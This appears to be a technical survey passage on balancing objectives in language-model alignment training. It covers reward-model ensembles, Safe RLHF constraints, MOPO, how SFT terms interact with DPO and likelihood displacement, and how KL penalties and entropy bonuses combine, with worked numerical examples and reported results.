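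Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, these methods prevented overoptimisation without reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy noticeably worse. Neither method requires a target score, but both address errors in a measure of overall quality, so a developer can't use them to decide how much of one objective to give up for another.

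### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the constrained treatment of helpfulness and harmlessness in *Safe RLHF*. They asked annotators to rank responses for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and to label each response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed with one another more often on these separate questions (69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.7%).

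The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the safety data trained a cost model. The cost model's loss uses the safe and unsafe labels as well as the rankings, so a cost above zero means harmful and a cost below zero means safe. An ordinary reward model has no such meaningful threshold, because rankings alone leave the zero point arbitrary.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, Dai and colleagues constrained the average cost, with a threshold of 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the others. This lets safe responses offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of 15, the average is −3, so the policy meets the threshold even though one response in ten is seriously harmful. Constraining the share of responses with a positive cost would prevent this.

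Their update changes the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

log λ ← log λ + αλ(J_C − d).

In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. If the average cost were −1, the violation would be 2, and one update would raise λ to 1.083. The policy loss is divided by 1 + λ, so the cost's share of the weight would rise from 50% to 52%. Because λ appears on the right-hand side of the update rule, a persistent violation makes λ grow faster and faster. If the violation stayed at 2, λ would pass 2 after seven updates and 60 after 14. A threshold that the policy can't meet is therefore especially damaging under this rule.

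Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an open model that followed instructions but often gave harmful answers. Over three rounds, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. In pairwise comparisons by people, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness (a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time). The model therefore improved on both objectives, as sense (b) requires. The constraint can't account for all of these gains, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

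A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 isolates the constraint's effect better. Weights of 5 or more, or 0.5 or less, improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. Since some fixed weight has the same optimum as the constrained problem, the advantage must come from how training proceeds or from gaps between the weights tested, and both are plausible. In the two-response example, the entire shift from mostly harmful to mostly safe happened between weights of 0.8 and 1.44, so testing only 0.5, 1 and 2 would have missed the 10% target.

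The constraint also depends on the cost model's accuracy. In the second and third rounds, the cost model classified about 85% of test responses correctly, so a policy could meet the threshold partly because of the cost model's errors. Even with a perfect cost model, there is sampling error. If 2 of 100 sampled responses are harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be 5%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and aims to provide one.

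Other successors change other parts of the method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty for violations. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off during text generation. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) handles several harmlessness constraints and aims to keep the policy safe during training as well as at the end.

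### Constraints without a reward model

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) applies constraints to training on preference pairs. Its method, MOPO, maximises the probability that people would prefer the model's response on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while requiring a minimum probability on every other objective. The solution has the same exponential form as the optimal policy for a weighted sum, with the constraints' multipliers as the weights. Because a finite dataset gives noisy estimates of these probabilities, MOPO applies the minimum to a deliberately low estimate.

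The table shows average scores from reward models after training Zephyr-7B on three objectives. PARM steers generation with a reward model that takes the user's priorities as input, and MODPO is a weighted-sum version of DPO.

| Training | Helpfulness | Humour | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
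| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat MODPO on all three objectives and PARM on two, but PARM scored higher on harmlessness. Every combined method scored well below the single-objective runs on those runs' own objectives, so sense (a) fails. MOPO also did well with two objectives, but not in every case. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored 0.53 and 0.51 on Zephyr, compared with 0.45 and 0.48 for PARM. On Mistral-7B, PARM was ahead on helpfulness, 0.48 to 0.45, and level on harmlessness. Many of these gaps are close to the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.01 to 0.05. The scores also come from reward models, so they could hide overoptimisation.

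Agnihotri and colleagues object to weights because it is hard to say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means in practice. But they don't know the right minimums for their constraints either, so they reset each one at regular intervals to a fixed fraction of the level the model recently reached. This avoids a search for the right values, but it doesn't fix an absolute minimum. If the fraction is 0.9, five resets could lower the minimum to 59% of its original value, even if the model meets its constraint throughout. A developer who needs a firm safety limit would have to set it separately.

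### Choosing the thresholds

A threshold is most useful when it refers to something the developer can measure and has a reason to limit, such as the share of harmful responses or the length of an answer. A threshold of −3 on average cost is hardly easier to interpret than a weight of 3. Thresholds meant to prevent overoptimisation are even harder to set, because finding them requires some access to the true objective, such as regular human ratings during training. They also depend on the reward models and on which other rewards are present, so changing one component can mean finding all the thresholds again.

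Constraints also treat the objectives unequally. Once the model meets a threshold, further improvement on that objective is not rewarded, and training may give up any margin the model already had. If 1% of a model's responses are harmful and the threshold is 5%, constrained training can raise the share to 5% to gain a little helpfulness. This satisfies the constraint but violates sense (b). Setting each threshold at the starting model's level or stricter avoids this. If every threshold is exactly at that level, they are achievable together, because the starting model already meets them all.

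## Adding imitation terms to preference losses

DPO uses a single loss to make the chosen response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities, so it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls more. Developers often add an SFT term on the chosen response to prevent this, but that term can work against the preference loss.

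### How the two aims interfere

Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of log π(y_c | x) and log π(y_r | x), so that each points in the direction that makes its response more likely. The gradient of the DPO loss on one pair is

−a(g_c − g_r), with a = β σ(−βm),

where m is how much more log-probability the chosen response has gained than the rejected one since the reference model. At the start m is zero and a is β/2. As the gap widens, a shrinks towards zero. To first order, a step with learning rate η changes the two log-probabilities by

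chosen: ηa(|g_c|² − g_c · g_r)

rejected: ηa(g_c · g_r − |g_r|²).

Each change depends on the other response's gradient. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the gap grows by ηa|g_c − g_r|², which is never negative. But the chosen response loses probability if g_c · g_r is greater than |g_c|², and the rejected response gains probability if g_c · g_r is greater than |g_r|². These can't both happen on the same pair, so both probabilities fall in the first case and rise in the second.

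For example, if g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (2, 1), the inner product is 2, while |g_c|² is 1 and |g_r|² is 5. In units of ηa, the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −3. The gap grows by 2, as intended, but both responses become less likely. Swapping the two gradients makes both more likely. This is the earlier condition for harmful gradient conflict, applied to the two halves of a single loss, and again the half with the shorter gradient gets worse.

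When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose and fell together. Over training, both tended to rise on Mistral-7B and fall on Llama-3-8B, while the gap between them widened on both models. The gradient of the rejected response's log-probability often had the larger norm, which makes both log-probabilities more likely to fall.

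Shared wording is one reason the gradients align. Suppose two responses differ in one word and then continue identically, and the model gives the next shared token a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.8 in the rejected one. The gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks as the token becomes more likely. If only two tokens are possible and both contexts rely on the same parameters, the upward push on the shared token's score is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2, so the token becomes less likely in both responses.

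Yuan, Zeng and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were single words, such as "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers ended with the same phrase, the chosen answer became less likely, and a longer phrase made the fall larger. However, the gradients measured in those runs did not meet the condition for a fall. The researchers suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose, so the condition explains the mechanism better than it predicts a whole run.

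*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) gives another explanation. It differentiates the loss with respect to the two probabilities and finds that the derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(y_c | x)/π(y_r | x). This ratio grows without limit as the rejected response becomes rare, and the paper concludes that DPO ends up merely suppressing rejected responses. But training changes parameters, and a rare response's probability changes with them only in proportion to its size. This cancels the larger derivative, so both gradients have the same coefficient a in the formula above. The pattern the paper describes does occur in its toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten responses. The chosen responses gained probability at first and then lost it, while responses that appeared in no training pair gained.

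### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses' average log-probability falls while the preference loss improves. Other responses gain that probability, and the result can be harmless or serious depending on which ones do.

In experiments with single prompts and one-word answers, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but in that case variants such as lowercase "yes" gained the probability.

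Displacement can occur because of how a model scores tokens. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector and scores each next token by the inner product of that vector with the token's output vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected one's. If the output vectors were single numbers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, then choosing "No" over "Never" would move the hidden vector in the positive direction. A step of +1 would add 1 to the score of "Yes", subtract 1 from "No" and subtract 2 from "Never". "No" would gain one point on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" would gain two points on "No". Training also adjusts the output vectors, which favours "No", and the result depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden vector is fixed, displacement can't occur in this one-token case.

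The same effect can weaken refusals. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe prompts, sampled two responses to each prompt, and trained the models by DPO to prefer refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. Training therefore pushed down the probability of one refusal in favour of a very similar one. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. The damage came entirely from the preference loss and the pairs it used, since there was no helpfulness objective competing with safety.

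Displacement is often harmless in general instruction following, where DPO regularly improves answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the largest drop for a single token in each response was typically about 10. A drop of 10 on one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write the rest in almost the same way. A fall in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore a reason to check what the model now writes instead, but it doesn't prove harm.

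### What an SFT term changes

With an SFT term of weight λ, the loss on a pair becomes L_DPO − λ log π(y_c | x), and its gradient is

−(a + λ)g_c + a g_r.

The imitation term adds ηλ|g_c|², which is never negative, to the change that DPO alone would make in the chosen log-probability at each step. The chosen response becomes more likely whenever g_c · g_r is less than (1 + λ/a)|g_c|², so a large enough λ always prevents displacement on that pair. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that four methods with an explicit imitation term consistently raised the chosen log-probability on the Reddit data.

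The term also adds ηλ(g_c · g_r) to the rejected log-probability. If the two gradients point in similar directions, imitating the chosen response makes the rejected one more likely too. The effect on the gap is the difference between these two additions,

ηλ(|g_c|² − g_c · g_r).

This is negative exactly when DPO alone would lower the chosen response's probability. On every pair where that happens, the SFT term therefore narrows the gap that DPO is meant to widen. The table shows this for the earlier example, with all changes in units of ηa.

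| λ divided by a | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| 1.25 | +0.25 | −0.5 | +0.75 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | +3 | −1 |

Both responses move in the intended direction only if λ is between a and 1.5a. Above that range, the rejected response becomes more likely, which could be the worse failure if that response is harmful. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length before subtracting, which always moves both responses in the intended direction. In this example, that is equivalent to setting λ to 1.24a.

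A fixed λ can't stay within such a range, because a shrinks as training succeeds. At β = 0.1, a starts at 0.05, so λ = 0.06 is 1.2 times a. Once βm reaches 3, a has fallen to about 0.005 and the same λ is nearly 13 times as large. The DPO part shrinks on pairs the model has learned while the SFT part continues, so the balance shifts towards imitation.

### Results at different weights

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (February 2026), Yuan, Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of general preference pairs, with the weight λ set to 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A λ of 0.03 scored best on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4's. The win rate adjusted for response length rose from 24.3% under plain DPO to 26.1%, while the unadjusted rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of pairs in which the model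 gave the chosen response the higher probability rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. Because they chose λ by its AlpacaEval score, even the small win-rate gain may be overstated.

They stopped at 0.5 because the weighted SFT loss then roughly equalled the DPO loss at the start of training, and they wanted the SFT term to act as a regulariser. But equal losses don't imply equal influence, because gradients determine the updates. The DPO loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, so the SFT loss must have been averaged per token, as a sum over a whole response would be far larger. Their controlled DPO run used β = 0.01, so a starts at 0.005. For a 300-token response, λ = 0.03 then adds 0.03/300, or 0.0001, to the coefficient on g_c, which is 2% of a. Even λ = 0.5 would add only a third of a. At its best setting, the SFT term could initially have reversed a fall in the chosen response's probability only on pairs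 where DPO was barely lowering it.

Im and colleagues found larger effects, most of them bad for the preference objective. They trained three models on UltraFeedback with and without the SFT term. The table's benchmark column gives the average change from the starting model on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. Preference accuracy is how often the trained model's implicit reward (its gain in log-probability over the reference model) is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one.

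| Model and training | Length-adjusted win rate | Change on benchmarks | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 23.7% | −2.80 | 80.7% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO with SFT | 20.1% | +3.88 | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 21.7% | −3.25 | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO with SFT | 4.1% | +0.53 | 37.7% |
| OLMo-7B, DPO | 9.0% | −1.58 | 71.1% |
| OLMo-7B, DPO with SFT | 2.7% | −4.89 | 59.1% |

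The SFT term lowered preference accuracy on all three models, as the formula for the gap would predict if many pairs had similar gradients. It also improved benchmark scores for two of the three, so the Mistral result looks like a trade-off between general ability and preferred style. The Llama figures may be unreliable, because the paper gives two different scores for the same combination on the older AlpacaEval 1, 76.4% and 93.5%, and a fall in win rate from 18.8% to 4.1% suggests that the run went wrong. The paper's hyperparameter tables list no SFT weight, so we can't tell from the results whether a smaller weight would have avoided the declines.

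A weight that works in one setup is a poor guide to what will work in another. In *Reg-DPO* (2025), which applies the same idea to video generation, results improved steadily as the SFT weight rose from 25 to 500. The effect of λ depends on its size relative to a. That ratio depends on β, how far training has progressed, and whether each loss is summed or averaged over tokens.

### Changing the pairs or the preference loss

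Selecting better pairs avoids the conflict instead of outweighing it. Razin and colleagues score each pair by a quantity called CHES, for centred hidden embedding similarity. If H_c and H_r are the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

H_c · H_r − |H_c|².

This score has the same form as the condition for a joint fall, with hidden vectors in place of gradients, and computing it takes only one forward pass over the data. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, an earlier proposal for spotting risky pairs, did not predict the falls.

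In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. Adding an SFT term to the loss on the full data also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals dropped again when more were kept. Most of the discarded pairs contained two refusals or two harmful answers, which carry little information about when to refuse. This helps explain why filtering did better, and its advantage may be smaller where most pairs contain a real contrast. The experiment covered only two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and one set of unsafe prompts.

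Another option is N-DPO, a method from Im and colleagues that adds a penalty when the total probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, moves away from its value under the reference model. Unlike an SFT term, the penalty is zero while the total stays at that value, so a fall in the rejected response's probability avoids the penalty only if the chosen response's probability rises. N-DPO's length-adjusted win rate was 0.9 to 3.3 points above DPO's on the three models, and its benchmark results were better on all three. N-DPO also changes DPO to use length-adjusted probabilities. In a separate comparison, the penalty itself contributed 0.7 to 1.9 points.

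HyPO, a method from Yuan, Yu and colleagues, changes how DPO uses the reference model. If the reference model strongly prefers the rejected response, *m* can be large, and *a* correspondingly small, even while the trained model still prefers that response. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs. In the comparison with the SFT term, HyPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.8% and an unadjusted one of 28.5%, so the weak signal on these pairs seems to have hurt DPO more than the missing imitation term did. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with a different measure. The chosen responses still lost probability under its loss, but less than under DPO.

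### Protecting abilities that the pairs don't cover

An SFT term on the chosen responses directly supports only those responses. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on 549 pairs about company filings, using length-adjusted DPO with β = 0.5 and an SFT weight of 0.5. Since both losses were averaged per token, λ was twice a from the start. The SFT term seems to have worked, because the chosen responses' log-probability stayed almost flat. At least 96% of the gap between chosen and rejected responses came from suppressing the rejected ones, whose tokens became about a million times less likely on average.

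The model still got much worse at sorting queries into five categories, with accuracy falling from 93.8% to 63.6%, averaged over eight runs. Accuracy at writing tool calls fell from 98.8% to 95.2%, and accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed. Partway through training, the model invented category labels for about a fifth of the queries. By the end that share had fallen to about a tenth, but the model was choosing the wrong category more often. A mismatch in format may explain the damage, because most of the chosen responses in the training pairs were long analytical answers, while the sorting task required a bare label. But the extraction task was also missing from the training pairs, and the model did about as well on it as before. There was no run without the SFT term, so it's unclear whether DPO, the SFT term or both caused the damage.

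An imitation term on unrelated text, like InstructGPT's document term, addresses this kind of damage more directly, and it predates DPO. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that reinforcement learning alone made the model worse than the GPT-3 model it started from at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing sensible endings to short passages (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. Adding the imitation term on pretraining data, with a coefficient of 27.8, reduced the declines on all of these tests and took the model past GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it remained behind on the others. Raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength did not reverse the declines on SQuAD and DROP, and lowered the reward.

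The coefficient of 27.8 multiplies a gradient whose size depends on how the losses are averaged, so it doesn't mean that ordinary text mattered 28 times as much as human preferences. Like the video weights, it isn't comparable with the 0.03 from the DPO sweep. The two terms also have different effects. The pretraining term covers a broad range of text and doesn't favour either response in a pair, while the SFT term helps keep the probability of particular answers from falling.

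Some published training recipes add an imitation (SFT) term to DPO, and others don't. Yuan described the term in November 2026 as "a common practical choice". Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes one with a weight of 0.2, at β = 0.1, partly to keep the chosen responses from losing probability. *Tülu 3* (2024), a recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, uses length-adjusted DPO without one. Meta also removed formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushed their probability up and down at once, and Meta's developers had seen models repeat themselves or stop abruptly as a result.

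## KL penalties and entropy bonuses in the same loss

An imitation term raises the probability of particular texts, while KL penalties and entropy bonuses act on the policy's whole distribution of responses. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model. The entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over many responses, which helps reinforcement learning continue to find new ones. Entropy is H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is zero if the policy always gives the same response and log n if it gives n responses equally often.

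Training maximises the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref) plus α H(π), where β sets the strength of the KL penalty and α sets the strength of the entropy bonus. The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, so changing β also changes the total weight on entropy.

### The optimum with both terms

Writing out the logarithm in the KL divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −H(π) − Σ π(y) log π_ref(y).

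The objective is therefore

J(π) = Σ π(y) [R(y) + β log π_ref(y)] + (α + β) H(π).

The expression in brackets acts as a reward, and the only other term is entropy with a total weight of α + β. The argument used earlier for the KL penalty alone then gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(α+β)) exp(R(y)/(α+β)).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this optimum in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, using α for the total entropy weight. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) has the same formula for coding agents.

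Raising the entropy coefficient α weakens the influence of both the reference model and the reward on the optimal policy. If the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and their rewards are equal, the optimum with the KL penalty alone is the reference model. With an entropy bonus added and α = β = 0.1, where β is the KL coefficient, the optimal probabilities are the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1 rescaled to sum to 1, which are 0.75 and 0.25. The reward also has less effect. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one has a reward 0.5 higher, the optimal probability of the better response is 0.993 with β = 0.1 and no entropy bonus, and 0.924 with α = 0.1 added.

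The joint optimum is the KL-only optimum raised to the power β/(α+β) and rescaled to sum to 1. The entropy bonus never changes which response is most likely, but it brings the probabilities closer together. Whether this raises the expected reward depends on β. In the next example, the reference probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.1, but the less likely response scores 0.3 higher. The table shows the probability of the higher-scoring response.

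| | α = 0 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

At the smaller β, the reward has already made the better response the more likely one, so the entropy bonus lowers its probability. At the larger β, the reference model still keeps that probability below one half, so the same bonus raises it. Sense (c) fails for a developer who expects a larger α to have the same effect on reward at every β. To reduce only the reference model's influence, the developer can raise α and lower β by the same amount, which leaves the reward's divisor unchanged.

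Raising entropy above that of the KL-penalised optimum requires giving up some reward or moving further from the reference model. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy while requiring at least as much reward as that optimum and no more KL divergence. Its solution has the same form as the one above, but only the KL-penalised optimum meets both requirements. Any other policy that met them would score at least as well on the KL-penalised objective, which has a unique maximum.

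### Several reference models

A developer might penalise divergence from two models at once, such as a general assistant and a medical specialist. Let their coefficients be β₁ and β₂, with β = β₁ + β₂ and shares aᵢ = βᵢ/β. Expanding the logarithms gives

Σ aᵢ KL(π ‖ πᵢ) = KL(π ‖ π̂) − log F,

where π̂ = π₁^a₁ π₂^a₂ / F, and F is the constant that makes π̂ sum to 1. Since F doesn't depend on the policy, the two penalties act as one penalty of strength β towards the normalised geometric mean of the two models. Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, prove this for any number of models.

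An earlier method combined the reference models with a harmonic mean, which comes from optimising a lower bound on the objective. If two equally weighted reference models assign two responses probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the harmonic mean gives the first response a probability of 0.79, while the exact answer is 0.75. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) notes that Aminian and colleagues' experiments used only two reference models, so they don't show how well the exact method works with more.

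As with the earlier product of specialist policies, a response can have nonzero probability only if every model gives it some. If one model gives three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the other gives (0, 0.4, 0.6), the combined reference puts all the probability on the middle response, which is neither model's most likely response. Penalising KL(πᵢ ‖ π) instead, with the policy as the second argument, leads to an ordinary average of the models, here (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). This penalty is an imitation term on text sampled from the reference models.

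The two-model example and the entropy example both give 0.75 because an entropy bonus is a KL penalty. For n possible responses, KL(π ‖ uniform) = log n − H(π), so adding α H(π) has the same effect as penalising divergence from a reference model that gives every response equal probability. For a language model, the possible responses include every string of tokens, almost all of which are gibberish.

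In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) argues that entropy bonuses help language models less than they help agents in robotics and games because the space of possible responses is so large. Shen's bound on the lost reward includes a term that grows with response length and vocabulary size. For a single correct response of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that term is about 11,500α, where α is the weight on the entropy bonus. At α = 0.001 the term is 11.5. Since a correct answer typically earns a reward of 1, the bound then guarantees nothing, though the actual loss may be far smaller. In a synthetic task with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

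### Varying the entropy coefficient

Slocum and colleagues add the bonus for its effect on the final policy. They show that if 80% of people prefer one response and 20% prefer another, a policy trained at β = 0.1 with a reference model that favors neither gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. A total entropy weight of 1 would restore the 80–20 split. A larger β could supply that weight, but it would also increase the reference model's influence, so they add entropy separately.

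In one study, researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a modified version of DPO, keeping β at 0.1 and varying the total weight on entropy from 0.1 to 1.1. They compared the results with ordinary DPO at higher sampling temperatures, which flatten each next-token distribution during generation. The modified version gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality on all nine pairs of measures. In a separate maths experiment, it solved 10% more of the hardest GSM8K problems than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, but ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Spreading probability helps when one success among many attempts is enough, but it makes a single attempt less reliable on problems the model can already solve.

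In reinforcement learning, developers usually add an entropy bonus to stop the policy from settling too early on a narrow set of solutions. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base using GRPO with several entropy coefficients. Raising the coefficient improved test accuracy and made responses longer on hard competition problems, but it lowered accuracy on GSM8K. At a coefficient of 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly on both datasets while responses became much longer.

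GRPO's normalisation may contribute to that instability. If every response to a problem is wrong, all the advantages are zero, and only the regularisers act on that problem. The entropy bonus then pushes the policy towards the uniform distribution, and nothing limits the drift unless the loss also includes a KL penalty.

Some runs need an entropy penalty instead of a bonus. In *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text. Entropy rose uncontrollably and the model began to produce gibberish, so they subtracted entropy from the objective.

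| Entropy penalty | Average accuracy on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% |
| 0.02 | 52.7% |
| 0.04 | 54.3% |
| 0.06 | 55.0% |
| 0.08 | 55.0% |

An entropy penalty is a negative α in the formula for the optimum. It sharpens the policy as long as β is larger than the size of the penalty. Otherwise the optimum puts all the probability on one response. Training that stops early may not reach that optimum, and in these runs the penalty mainly seems to have counteracted a drift towards randomness.

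### Coefficients that adjust during training

A constant entropy coefficient can also stop working partway through a run. In one of Shen's GRPO runs, entropy was stable until step 200, then fluctuated sharply while performance levelled off. Shen's method, AEnt, raises the coefficient when entropy falls below a chosen range and lowers it when entropy rises above that range. It also computes entropy only over the model's more probable tokens at each step, so the uniform reference covers plausible continuations instead of all strings.

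Zhang and colleagues' method, AER, sets a target equal to a fixed fraction of the model's initial entropy. After each update, it raises a global coefficient by a fixed step if entropy is below the target and lowers it if entropy is above, much like the multiplier for a constraint. It then scales the coefficient for each problem by

max(0, ρ − g)/ρ,

where g is the share of correct responses in the group and ρ is a cutoff. If ρ is 0.5, a problem with 25% correct responses gets half the global coefficient, and one with at least 50% gets none. The full coefficient applies when every response is wrong, which is also when the reward gives no signal.

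| Model and training | One attempt | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 43.9% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Clip-Cov | 50.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, AER | 51.1% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, Clip-Cov | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, AER | 55.4% | 76.0% |

These are averages over four maths benchmarks. Clip-Cov has no entropy bonus but limits the updates that reduce entropy most. It comes within 0.4 to 1.9 points of AER, so most of the gain over GRPO seems to come from controlling entropy in some way rather than from AER's particular rule.

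When the loss includes a KL penalty, an adaptive entropy coefficient also changes the penalty's effect. If β stays at 0.01 while α rises from 0 to 0.01, the power on the reference model falls from 1 to ½.

*EPO* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act over 30 or more turns and receive a reward only at the end. It adds an entropy bonus and a second term that penalises tokens whose entropy falls outside a range around the past average entropy. Let λ be the bonus coefficient and c the strength of the second term relative to the bonus. The combined weight on a token's entropy is λ(1 + c) below the range, λ inside it and λ(1 − c) above it. The paper's performance bound is meaningful only if c is below 1, and the second term then weakens the bonus above the range without reversing it.

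On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the method raised PPO's average success rate from 38.4% to 96.8%, but GRPO's only from 81.6% to 83.8%. Without the second term, the PPO agent levelled off at 50% to 60%, so a plain entropy bonus does not explain the full gain. Xu and colleagues also tried a larger bonus for early turns than for late ones. Entropy in the early turns barely changed, which they attribute to the turns sharing parameters.

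### Varying the KL coefficient

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested a KL penalty against rewards that directly favour low entropy. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, using its own confidence as the reward instead of test results. One reward was the response's average log-probability per token. If the log-probabilities were summed instead of averaged, the expected reward would be exactly −H(π), so combining a reward of c log π(y) with a KL penalty of weight β would give entropy a total weight of β − c. If c is larger than β, the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response.

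The table compares results at the end of training with and without a KL coefficient of 0.005. The model's responses were about 7,300 tokens long early in training, and the limit was 8,192 tokens.

| Confidence reward | Accuracy, no KL | Tokens, no KL | Accuracy, with KL | Tokens, with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform | 9.3% | 607 | 13.0% | 1,460 |
| Low token entropy | 13.9% | 8,100 | 12.7% | 1,038 |
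| Average log-probability | 13.9% | 8,000 | 14.2% | 1,170 |
| Gap between top two tokens | 13.3% | 8,180 | 14.1% | 1,170 |

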